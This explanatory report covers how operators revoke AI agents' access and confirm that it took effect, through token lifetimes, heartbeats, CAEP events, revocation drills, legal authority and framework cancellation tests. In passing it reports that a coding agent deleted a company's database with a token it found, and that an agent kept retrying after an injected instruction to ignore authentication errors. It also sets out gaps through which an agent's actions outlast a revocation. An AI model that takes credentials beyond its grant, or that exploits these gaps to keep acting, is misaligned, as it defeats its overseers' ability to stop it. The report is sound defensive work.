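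Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to get every gateway to stop trusting that key, which brings back the original problem of delivering the revocation. Deochake suggests keeping the key in protected hardware. If the parent is an AI agent and starts misbehaving, its heartbeats will continue until somebody stops it, so it seems safer to produce them in a separate program that the operator controls. Deochake tested the scheme on a single machine with simulated network faults, so its behaviour across real data centres is not yet known.

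### Ten methods under the same fault

Liu and colleagues compared ten revocation methods in a simulation (E-B17) of 1,000 gateways, blocking the operator's messages to some of them. They set requirements in advance for how many gateways received an explicit revocation, how many calls the gateways wrongly accepted, how much legitimate work they refused, whether the method left evidence for an audit, and how much traffic it used. A method had to meet every requirement to pass.

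Only push with independent repair and log polling passed when 20% of deliveries were blocked. In the first, a gateway that misses a message can learn of the revocation from other gateways or a readable log. In the second, gateways fetch a signed log of revocations every ten seconds. "Stale calls" are calls that a gateway accepted after the revocation.

| Deliveries blocked | Method | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway (limit 8.1) |
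|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with independent repair | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| 50% | Push with independent repair | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 |

A service that polls every ten seconds learns that a permission has ended after an average delay of five seconds, so 50 stale calls imply about ten calls a second. The number of stale calls doesn't change when more deliveries fail, presumably because the fault left the log reachable. At the same call rate, push with repair had an average delay of less than a tenth of a second.

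Liu and colleagues report that push with repair failed the test when half the deliveries were blocked, because it exceeded its message limit. An operator need not give this failure much weight. The method used 3.5 more messages per gateway than log polling but let through about one-thirtieth as many stale calls. Most companies would accept the extra messages unless their network was very constrained.

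Push without repair reached only 80% of the gateways, which is a real weakness. The heartbeat and cache models failed partly because neither sends an explicit revocation event or leaves audit evidence, but both would still have stopped the agent when the heartbeat or the cached permission expired. A query on every call used 600 messages per gateway, far above the limit, although a company with few gateways and fast servers might accept that load.

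These models are simplified, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as tests of any real implementation. They also did not measure how often deliveries fail in practice, so the 20% and 50% figures are assumptions. The simulation supports a modest recommendation that each gateway have a second way to learn of a revocation, one that doesn't depend on the route that carries the first message.

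### When the check is unavailable

With every method except plain expiry, a gateway sometimes can't find out whether a permission is still valid. Deochake argues that gateways should fail closed by default, refusing an agent's request when this happens, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. He contrasts this with OAuth introspection, which he describes as failing open, or allowing the request. But introspection doesn't require failing open, and Liu and colleagues modelled it both ways. When their gateways failed closed and 20% of status checks were blocked, the company lost 20% of its legitimate work. They don't recommend one rule for every case.

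Suppose the company's gateways check every call with the identity provider, which goes down for ten minutes. If the gateways fail closed, the company loses all 300,000 calls its agents attempt in that time. If they fail open, nothing goes wrong unless somebody has revoked an agent or needs to revoke one during those ten minutes. When the outage is accidental and the calls are harmless, failing open seems better.

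If the gateway fails open, an attacker who has stolen an agent's token can keep using it by blocking the gateway's status checks, so the outage happens just when the company needs to revoke the token. If the gateway fails closed, the attacker can no longer do this, but blocking the same checks halts every agent. The company has to decide whether it would rather risk halting its agents or risk misuse of a stolen token, and the answer may differ between a gateway that serves product descriptions and one that handles invoice payments.

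A gateway that fails open can still check a self-contained token's signature, permitted actions and expiry time by itself, so it never has to admit an agent whose token has expired. If the same identity provider issues tokens and answers status queries, an outage also prevents renewals, so agents with 5-minute tokens would all stop within five minutes. In that case, failing open with short tokens has the same effect as failing closed after a short delay, which may be a sensible compromise for work that can tolerate a revoked agent continuing for up to five minutes.

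The gateway can also treat an unanswered check as a separate result. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, includes "Stale/Unknown" among the possible outcomes of a decision, alongside options such as holding a transaction or sending it for review. A purchase order can wait in a queue until the identity provider is back, so the company doesn't lose the order or risk approving it under a permission that has ended. This works for actions that can wait an hour or two, but not when an agent needs the result before it can take its next step.

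### Matching the method to the risk

Blackburn and colleagues base the freshness of each check on the transaction's risk, so a low-risk transaction may rely on a stored status, while a high-risk one may require a live query. Their risk factors include the amount, whether the payment is reversible, the history with the payee and any unusual behaviour. For payments, they add a credential that works once, for one transaction, so that a thief could not use it to pay somebody else. The white paper describes a vendor's own design and is not evidence of how well it works, but grading checks by risk makes sense because it reduces the number of live queries. If 2% of the company's calls move money, checking only those calls live takes 10 queries a second instead of 500.

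A company can therefore use several methods at once, even for a single agent. If the agent that edits customer records in the earlier example used 5-minute tokens and a person took 5 minutes to decide, somebody would have 6 of the permitted 16 minutes to notice the problem.

The table starts from what a wrong call could do. Its delays are worst cases and exclude actions already under way.

| What a wrong call could do | Suitable method | Worst-case P | If the check is unavailable |
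|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, such as reading public product data | 60-minute self-contained tokens | 60 minutes | Continue until the token expires |
| Damage that staff can reverse, such as edits to internal records | 5-minute self-contained tokens | 5 minutes | Continue until the token expires |
| Faster damage that is still reversible, such as bulk edits | Status query with a 60-second cache | 1 minute | Use the cached answer, then hold or refuse |
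| Damage through any of many gateways on an unreliable network | Push with independent repair, backed by 5-minute tokens | Seconds if the news arrives, otherwise 5 minutes | Continue until the token expires |
| Damage by many sub-agents under one coordinator | Heartbeats every 10 seconds, 30-second maximum age | 40 seconds | Refuse once the last heartbeat is too old |
| Irreversible harm, such as payments, deletions or disclosure of private data | Live query on every call, with a hard limit or approval beforehand | About one query | Refuse, or hold for a person |

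## Revoking access in every system and confirming that it took effect

All of these methods carry out an identity provider's decision, so they don't affect credentials that the provider doesn't control. To revoke an agent's access everywhere, an operator first needs a list of everything the agent could use to get in.

### Listing the agent's credentials

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent has been running for a year, and staff have kept giving it more to do. It now also enters invoices in an accounting package, reads sales figures with a password written into one of its scripts, and compares prices through its login at another company's website. Its inventory might look like this:

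| Credential | Can the identity provider cancel it? | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Access and refresh tokens for the stock database | Yes | Revoking both, once the gateways learn of it or the access token expires |
| Supplier's API key | No | The supplier cancels the key |
| Account inside the accounting package | Only if the package depends on the identity provider for sign-in | The package's administrator disables the account and ends its open sessions |
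| Database password in a script | No | The database administrator changes the password |
| Session at the price-comparison website | No | The website's owner ends the session |

In *Shadow AI Does Not Read Your Org Chart*, Banerjee (2026) judges that most agents still sign in with a shared key or a long-lived token in a configuration file, which every copy of the agent reuses for every task. He gives no figures and works for Saviynt, an identity company, but NIST's description of how people set up agents supports his view. Shared credentials are harder to revoke because cancelling a key that five agents use stops all five. An administrator who doesn't know what else depends on a password may hesitate to change it in an emergency. The inventory should therefore list every program that uses each credential, who can cancel it, and how to reach that person at night.

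If the workshop's gateway attaches the supplier's key to each order, blocking the agent at the gateway also cuts it off from the supplier, unless the agent finds a copy of the key in a script or a log.

Agents also use credentials nobody meant to give them. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on a user's machine. Help Net Security's *Orchid Security targets AI agent risk with drift detection and kill switches* describes a product that records which accounts and applications agents actually use, as well as those configured for them. Orchid claims that 57% of enterprise identity is "unseen and unmanaged", but the figure comes from its own research and helps to sell the product. The method still makes sense, and a company can approximate it without buying anything. Staff can search code and configuration files for keys, list the local accounts in each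 application, and compare the results with the destinations in the agent's network logs. If the agent contacts a service that isn't in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete.

Banerjee also cites a 2026 survey in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI systems, while 59% admitted that some AI was running outside their governance. He thinks the two figures can't both be true, but a company may be able to see an agent and still have no way to stop it.

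Sometimes another company holds the credential. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. According to Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, the breach affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers copied data from 8 to 17 August, and Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but one of its customers, Cloudflare, heard about the breach only on 23 August. The data exposed at Cloudflare included 104 API tokens. Revoking Drift's tokens could not invalidate these, and for three days after the revocation Cloudflare did not know that it had to invalidate them separately.

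Kolhe, who works at the identity company Okta, blames the lack of a protocol for sharing revocations between companies. A suitable protocol became final on 2 September 2025, less than two weeks after Drift revoked its credentials. It helps only companies that have connected to it.

### One revocation through Shared Signals

The protocol has two parts. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system, the transmitter, sends security events to another, the receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, including "session revoked". Suppose the workshop's identity provider is the transmitter, and the stock database has a receiver that forwards events to its gateways.

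The receiver has to arrange for the events in advance. Under the *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), the receiver creates a stream, lists the event types it wants, and chooses whether the transmitter will push events or hold them for collection. The transmitter replies with the types it will send, which may be fewer than the receiver requested. An operator should check that "session revoked" is among them and that the stream covers the agent. Some transmitters start each stream with no subjects and send nothing about an agent until the receiver adds that agent to the stream.

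When an administrator revokes the agent's session, the identity provider creates and signs a short message. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a format for this message. It names the issuer, the recipient and the session, and can include the reason and the time of the revocation. The message also records when it was created, so if it includes the revocation time, the receiver can calculate how long the issuer took to create it. In one of the profile's invented examples, the issuer took 168 seconds.

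The identity provider pushes the message to the receiver, which validates it and replies with the code 202, "Accepted". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, specifies in its delivery standard, *Push-Based SET Using HTTP* (2020), that this reply acknowledges successful transmission and has an empty body. The reply therefore could not include a report on the gateways even if the receiver had one.

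After this, the receiver should find the agent's sessions and have the gateways refuse them. But the framework by Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets each deployment decide how to treat an event, from using it as background information to enforcing it without exception. A receiver that only logs the revocation can still comply with the framework, and it sends the transmitter the same 202 response as a receiver that enforces it.

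The message also has to identify the agent in a form the receiver can process. The framework covers "robotic principals" as well as people, but its standard fields for a subject include user, device, session and application, and there is none for an agent. Companies can add one. If the transmitter marks the added field as critical, a receiver that can't process it must discard the whole event, and the agent keeps its access. If the field isn't critical, the receiver may ignore it and act on the rest, which could end all the manager's sessions. Giving the agent its own identifier in a standard field avoids both problems.

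A stream can also stop working long before anyone needs it. A transmitter may set an inactivity timeout, after which it can pause, disable or delete the stream. Receiving events on a push stream doesn't reset the timer, so the receiver has to call the transmitter's management interface. The transmitter must announce that it is pausing or disabling a stream, but this rule doesn't explicitly cover deletion. A receiver can guard against a timeout by regularly requesting a verification event, which resets the timer and tests the connection, but the framework only recommends that transmitters offer this service.

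### Current status and support

The OpenID Foundation approved both specifications as final, so they cannot be revised further. But they leave so much optional that two compliant products may still fail to work together. To fix this, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) proposes a minimum set of features, including verification events, that every transmitter must offer.

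That profile is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise it and restart the reviews. The reviews take 75 days and the vote another 14, so the profile can't become final before mid-December. Even then, buyers will need to check which of the listed uses a compliant product supports, because the February draft lets an implementation comply by supporting only some of them. A compliant product could handle changes in device status but not revoked sessions.

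Support in products is uneven. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, can push the events or hold them for collection, but Liu and colleagues, who used version 26.7 in their tests, describe the feature as experimental. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation has a similar name to CAEP, but a service that responds to Microsoft's events may not accept standard messages from another vendor. Banerjee has the impression that few companies have connected CAEP to their agents' identities.

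An operator can check a transmitter that supports automatic discovery by reading its published settings file, `ssf-configuration`, which lists its delivery methods and shows whether it offers verification. No such file shows what a receiver does with a revocation, so the operator has to ask the receiver's vendor or run a test.

### Asking another server to revoke everything

A "session revoked" event reports a decision that the sender has already made. A security tool may instead need to tell another company's authorisation server, which issues tokens for that company's services, to cancel every token it has issued to one account. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that names the user, unlike OAuth's existing revocation request, which names a single token.

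The server that receives the request must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before it issues any more tokens. It should also invalidate the access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because it may be impossible with self-contained tokens. If the request is valid, the server replies with code 204, which means only that revocation has begun.

The server may send a second message, a CAEP event, back to the sender when it has finished. This is optional too, and the server's published settings have no field showing whether it supports this, so the two companies have to agree on it beforehand.

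The proposal suits people better than agents. A person needs a password and perhaps a phone to sign in again, but an agent with a stored secret may be able to do so within a second. Somebody therefore also has to disable the agent's account or secret. If the agent works under its manager's account, the request would also log the manager out of every device.

*Global Token Revocation* is an expired draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, and it has no official standing. Vendors can still implement it, but other companies' servers may not accept the revocation requests it defines.

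### Six stages between the order and the effect

The 202 and 204 responses are easy to mistake for confirmation that the agent has lost its access. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages to show how much of it may still be unfinished after either response.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The identity provider's log |
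| C1 | The transmitter has stored a signed event in its queue | The queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged delivery | The 202 reply |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | The receiver's records |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent | A receipt from each gateway |
| C5 | None of the agent's forbidden actions has taken effect during a set period | The stock database itself |

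They call a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it (C0), every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent (C4), and no forbidden action has taken effect (C5). C1 to C3 show progress but can't establish that a revocation is complete. For example, two revocations could have identical records up to C3. In one, the receiver notifies all its gateways. In the other, a network fault cuts off one gateway, which continues to admit the agent. The records up to C3 don't distinguish these cases, so anyone relying on them alone could wrongly call the second revocation complete.

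The evidence for C5 has to come from outside the gateway. Even if the gateway's log shows that it refused every call, an agent that also had the database password from the script could still add rows to the table.

### The test on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues reproduced this fault on 16 rented cloud machines. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, each controlling four gateways. The gateways stood in front of a file store and a database. After each revocation, a test program sent 225 calls to the gateways. Any call that a gateway let through would create a file or a database row.

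With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then added a firewall rule that stopped the second receiver from contacting its gateways but left every other connection open. The receiver still replied with a 202 and stored the revocation, so the records showed no problem up to C3. Its four gateways did not receive the revocation and admitted all 112 calls sent to them, and every call took effect. When the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the revocation and refused every call again.

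The researchers repeated the sequence 30 times, then built a second set of 16 machines and repeated it 30 more times. The result was 112 of 225 every time, or 49.78%, because they had assigned 112 of the calls to the gateways they were going to cut off. The percentage depends on this layout, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in real companies. If the second receiver had controlled one gateway out of eight, the share would have been about an eighth.

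The test is still useful because it rules out other explanations. The calls succeeded because four gateways had not registered the revocation, even though Keycloak correctly recorded that it had delivered the event. An administrator who looked only at Keycloak would have had no reason to investigate.

Keycloak can also hold events for a receiver to collect. In a related test, this worked when the researchers configured a receiver to collect events from the start. But once a receiver had acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak no longer listed it as pending, so collecting events later would not have recovered it. A backup therefore has to be triggered by a missing gateway receipt or read from a separate log of revocations.

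### The test with a live agent

The first test used a fixed list of calls, but a real agent can change its plans after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing test agent, driven by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini model, on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked the agent's session as soon as its first tool call finished, and returned the result of that call to the agent only after both receivers had acknowledged the revocation notice.

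| | Normal delivery | Gateways cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

With normal delivery, the agent made about two more calls per active run, all of which failed. With the gateways cut off, it made about 19. Most of the difference is probably because the agent gave up after a few refusals. An operator can't count on an agent giving up, since Deochake's agent kept trying after a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors.

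Like the 112 calls, the 145 changes are not an incident rate. The model was small and dated, and it completed only 4 of the 60 tasks in the whole experiment, so many of its calls may have been pointless. A more capable agent might make fewer calls and do more with each. Other agents can also continue to change data after the identity provider and both receivers have recorded the revocation.

### Collecting the receipts

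Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that gathers gateway receipts and checks them against the files and database rows that the agent's calls produced. It labels each revocation as complete, partial, uncertain or violated. If an action gets through before a late receipt arrives, the verdict stays "violated".

They compared three rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating the receiver's stored event as completion (C3) gave the wrong answer in the other seven. Waiting for all the gateway receipts (C4) still gave five wrong answers, because the monitor lacked evidence about the effects or because calls had already got through. The full check made no mistakes. The researchers chose the cases to include these faults, so the results show what each rule overlooks but give little indication of how often it would fail in use.

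With 1,024 gateways, the monitor finished 95% of checks in under 8 milliseconds, although storing all the receipts took 3.8 seconds. For the company with 50 gateways, making each gateway produce a receipt would be harder than the check itself. Until the receipts arrive, the company can hold the agent's riskier calls or check each one with the identity provider.

A result of "complete" applies only to the gateways on the monitor's list, the expected calls and the monitoring period. If the inventory omits the accounting package, the monitor won't check it.

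### What Okta's kill switch does

A product's "kill switch" may cover only the first part of this process. Okta sells a service for managing agents' identities, and Okta uses the term for something an administrator does by hand:

1. Disable the agent's record.
2. Disable the application linked to it.
3. Disable the associated authorisation server.

The agent can then no longer obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Revoking those tokens should therefore be a fourth step in the written procedure.

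The third step could also affect other agents. If several agents get their tokens from the same authorisation server, disabling that server will prevent all of them from renewing their tokens. An operator should find out which agents share a server before an emergency, and may prefer to give a high-risk agent its own.

The switch has no automatic trigger. Okta plans to add ones based on an agent's behaviour, but for now it advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual response procedure. The decision delay, H, therefore includes the time an administrator needs to read the alert, sign in and complete all the steps. Kolhe argues that revocation has to be immediate across every company an agent deals with, which is well beyond what his employer's product does today.

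### A revocation drill

An operator can measure all of this by running the live test with a disabled agent at every enforcement point. The only special software the test needs is a script that sends calls and records the responses.

1. Give the test agent the same kinds of credential as the real one, including any static keys and local accounts, but separate copies of them.
2. Choose a harmless call for every enforcement point in the inventory. The best choice is a write to an empty test table, with a number that identifies the call, because the table then shows independently which calls took effect. For another company's service, agree on a test key and a harmless request with the owner.
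3. Address each gateway separately. If the calls go through a load balancer, which distributes traffic among gateways, they may miss the faulty one.
4. Synchronise the clocks, then send a call to each point every five seconds. Confirm that every point accepts the calls, since a call that was failing already can't show that revocation works.
5. Have the person who would be on duty revoke the agent by the normal emergency procedure. Record when that person gives the order.
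6. Let the agent try to renew its tokens and sign in again. Continue until the longest token lifetime and cache time have passed, even if every call is failing by then.
7. For each enforcement point, record the last call it accepted. Compare the list with the test table.

The last accepted call at the slowest point gives P, though calls five seconds apart can understate it by up to five seconds. For the company with 50 gateways, calls at that interval would add 10 a second to its usual 500, or 42,000 in a 70-minute drill. A call that times out doesn't count as a refusal, because the gateway may have passed it on before the connection failed. The test table will usually show whether it did.

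Suppose the company pushes revocations to its gateways and uses 5-minute tokens as a backup. The drill might produce these results:

| Enforcement point | Last accepted call after the order | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 48 gateways | Under 5 seconds | The message arrived |
| 2 gateways | 4 minutes 40 seconds | The message got lost, and the token expired |
| Accounting package | 38 minutes | The package kept its own session open |
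| Supplier | Still accepting after 70 minutes | The API key never expires |

The agent could still order goods after 70 minutes, so the drill has established only that P is longer than that. Reporting only the typical delay would make the result look excellent, because more than 90% of the enforcement points stopped the agent within five seconds. The company should fix the supplier's key first, then the accounting package. The backup worked as intended at the two gateways, but somebody should find out why they missed the message.

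A second drill should include a fault to test whether anybody notices missing receipts. The operator can block the connection between one receiver and its gateways, as Liu and colleagues did.

Developers can test the Shared Signals connection separately. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists caep.dev, a free site for trying out transmitters and receivers. A successful test there would show that messages can get through, but the operator would still have to test the gateways.

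### When the other party doesn't know

Even when a revocation takes effect in every system, the company can still be legally bound by what the agent does next. In common-law countries, a person or company that lets others believe an agent may act for it can be responsible for the agent's dealings after withdrawing permission. Revocation ends the agent's actual authority, but not necessarily its apparent (or ostensible) authority, which depends on what the other party could reasonably believe.

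*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. It cites section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, and the 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn*. In that case, a man presented somebody as his agent and later became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. He was still bound to a trader who dealt with the agent without knowing about his insanity.

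The workshop's supplier could be in a similar position. It has filled the purchasing agent's orders for a year, and nobody tells it that the workshop revoked the agent's permission on Tuesday. If the agent still has the API key and orders more drill bits on Wednesday, the supplier may be entitled to payment.

How far courts will extend the old rule to software is less certain, since an AI agent isn't a legal person and the precedents concern human agents. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case didn't involve revoked authority, but it suggests that a company will struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

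Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which a revocation also goes to the other party's software, which then refuses the agent. A contract between the companies would specify that the recorded revocation counts as notice and who bears any loss in the meantime. Legislation would determine whether the record also counts as notice to companies without a contract. The proposal still needs testing in practice.

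The workshop can get much of the benefit without new technology. Its contract with the supplier can name an address for revocation notices and state that the agent's authority ends when a notice arrives there. The emergency procedure should include sending that notice, and the inventory should list the address next to the supplier's API key. If the two companies later disagree about Wednesday's order, when the notice arrived may matter more than when the identity provider revoked the token.

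## Stopping sub-agents, queued jobs and actions already under way

A revocation drill shows whether services refuse an agent's own calls. But by the time somebody revokes the agent's token, it may have handed part of its work to other programs, which may no longer need the token.

### What can outlive a revoked token

Suppose that on Friday the workshop's purchasing agent asked a sub-agent to compare prices and gave it its own, narrower token. The purchasing agent also queued an order for cutting fluid, which the ordering system will process overnight, and set a timer to start another stock check on Monday. The supplier is holding 20 boxes of gloves for the workshop and will ship them on Saturday unless somebody cancels. Another order timed out, so the software that sends orders will retry it in an hour.

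At 5 p.m. the manager revokes the agent's token, and every gateway refuses it within seconds. All five pieces of work can still continue.

| What remains | Why revoking the token may not stop it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent with a derived token | Services check the sub-agent's own token, which is still valid | Revoking the derived token, or checking the grant it came from |
| Queued order | The ordering system sends it with its own credential | Checking the agent's permission again just before sending |
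| Timer | The scheduler starts a new job, perhaps with a new token | Disabling the timer and any job it has already created |
| Reservation | The supplier completes it without asking for the token again | Telling the supplier to release the goods |
| Retry | The sending software has stored the order and repeats it | Deleting the retry, then checking whether the original attempt worked |

Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes an operator who does everything that seems necessary to stop an agent. The operator receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the original token and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are correct, but they don't cover a queue that had already accepted a message from the agent. A remote worker uses that message to turn a reservation into a purchase.

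Work also gets harder to stop as it progresses. A service can usually discard a task that an agent has only proposed. An accepted task may already be in a queue, and a running task may have passed credentials to other programs. Near the end, a cancellation may arrive at the same moment as the final commit.

The workshop can fix the queue fairly easily. Each entry should record the permission under which the agent created it, and the ordering system should check that permission immediately before sending the order. The overnight delay then does no harm because the check comes after it.

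### What a cancellation request promises

An operator can also ask the system doing the work to cancel it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, supports this through an extension for long jobs. A tool's server can reply to a call with a task identifier instead of a result, and the agent's software then uses the identifier to check the task's status at intervals or to cancel it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server decides for each request whether to create a task, so some calls never get an identifier and can't be cancelled this way.

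The software can send a `tasks/cancel` request at any time. The server acknowledges the request but "is not obligated to stop the work", according to the Model Context Protocol's overview. The protocol's guidance for server developers adds that the acknowledgement is an empty reply and that the task may still end with a status other than "cancelled". Software that stops checking after the acknowledgement could therefore miss a task that later completes.

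These rules are recent. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) described tasks as an experimental part of the November 2025 version. The Agentic AI Foundation says the new extension is in the version dated 28 July 2026. Support varies between products, so an operator should check which version each server uses before relying on cancellation.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes these agents as "potentially opaque", meaning that they need not expose their internal workings to each other. Zhu and Wang read A2A's cancellation operation as an attempt to cancel, with no guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.

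Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, states that after cancelling another agent's task, "if supported", the caller should expect no more updates about it. This makes cancellation difficult to verify, because the caller may hear nothing even if a job that the other agent started elsewhere is still running.

It is reasonable that both protocols guarantee so little, because a remote service may receive a request to stop when it is already too late, and no protocol can prevent that. An operator should still send the request, since it often prevents unnecessary work, but should also check the systems the work could have changed for evidence that it has stopped.

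### Actions that run during an approval pause

Cancellation can also fail inside the operator's own software. Many developers build agents with a framework, a code library that schedules the model's tool calls. Frameworks commonly let a developer pause an agent for human approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether anything still happens after each of these controls takes effect.

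His main tests used no AI model, because he wanted to measure the frameworks rather than a model's choices. He wrote very small workflows in which each action added a line to a log, then compared the time of each action with the time of the pause, cancellation or timeout. He decided before each test which result would count as a failure.

Khan tested six frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, when a step contained an approval request and another action in parallel, the other action ran during the pause. One of the five is a JavaScript version of another, so the result covers four independent designs.

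Suppose an agent decides, in a single step, to refund a customer and email them that the money is on its way. The developer has required approval only for the refund, so the framework holds the refund but sends the email. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already received a false promise. Someone who assumed the whole agent was waiting would not expect this.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with three to eight parts, including one approval request and one to three actions. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and independent branches run at the same time within each round.

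| When the action was due | Actions that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same round as the approval request, on a parallel branch | 577 of 577 |
| Later round, on a parallel branch | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

In LangGraph, the pause prevents the next round from starting but does not interrupt the current one. A faster reviewer would not help, because the parallel action finishes before anyone can reject it. Developers can avoid the problem by placing a consequential action after the approval request instead of in parallel with it.

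### Actions that arrive after a cancellation or timeout

Khan's other tests looked for actions that took effect after the framework had reported that the run was over.

| Framework | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
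| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | The framework reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

A worker thread runs alongside the main part of a program, and cancelling the main part doesn't necessarily interrupt it. Khan found that in three of the Python frameworks, the same kind of tool stopped cleanly when it was written to run without a worker thread. Whether cancellation works can thus depend on a programming detail that an operator never sees. In LangGraph.js, even tools without worker threads finished their actions after cancellation.

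The timeout results show that frameworks can do better. The OpenAI Agents SDK refuses to put a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer discovers the problem while building the agent. The figures for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework should be read cautiously, because the versions Khan tested had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so he had to impose one from outside.

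Resuming an agent after an approval can also repeat actions it has already taken. Both versions of LangGraph restarted the paused step from its beginning, so an action that came before the approval request in that step ran twice. A purchasing agent built this way might reserve goods, wait for the manager's approval and then reserve them again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Three of the other frameworks avoided it by keeping a record of completed work.

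Developers sometimes move to a more robust engine to solve such problems. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed action so that a restart doesn't repeat it. Temporal prevented the duplicates, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for a decision, and actions still took effect after timeouts. Cancellation worked only if the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, a documented requirement. Temporal does not claim that an approval on one branch pauses the others, so operators need to plan around this limitation.

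### How often agents trigger the problem

The approval failure occurs only when a model requests several actions at once. On ten tasks that Khan wrote himself, GPT-4o requested an action needing approval together with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs in which it requested that action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to produce the pattern. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), a consequential action ran during the pause. This happened every time a model produced the pattern, which confirms the mechanism. The 18% rate is a much weaker guide to ordinary use, because Khan had selected the tasks and his test placed the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential action itself, the framework holds that action, and only the calls alongside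 it go ahead.

The pattern was rare in everyday episodes. Khan examined customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark he did not help write. Of the models' 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, none also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

Whether an agent requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's general habits. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common, at least in benchmarks, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks require two or more changes to data. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may request actions together more or less often. An operator can get a better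 estimate by searching an agent's logs for steps that contain more than one consequential action.

Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users of three frameworks. Most concerned repeated work or mixed-up approval requests, and none described an action running while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, but so far the evidence for it comes from tests.

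### A gate outside the framework

Fixing each framework separately would take time, and an update could bring the fault back. Khan instead built SoundGate, an enforcement point that runs as a separate program and remembers what it has already decided. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code sends the gate the run's identifier, the action's identifier and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through four checks:

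1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until somebody decides.

The gate releases any action that passes all four checks. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can keep calculating, but the gate blocks its order. If the developer has marked a parallel email as needing approval, the email waits, as the refund does, while lookups on other branches continue.

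If the software creates a new identifier each time it retries an action, the gate will treat the retry as a new action and may release the same action twice. If two different orders share an identifier, the gate will reject the second. An identifier based on the workshop's own order number would avoid both mistakes, provided the software assigns the number before its first attempt.

When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause. He also tested the gate on ordinary work, using 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval. It released all 20 of the agent's legitimate writes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and 3.3 at most. Nobody would notice that delay in episodes lasting 30 to 40 seconds. The gate handled about 12,000 requests a second while keeping a permanent record on disk, 24 times the load of the company with 1,000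 agents.

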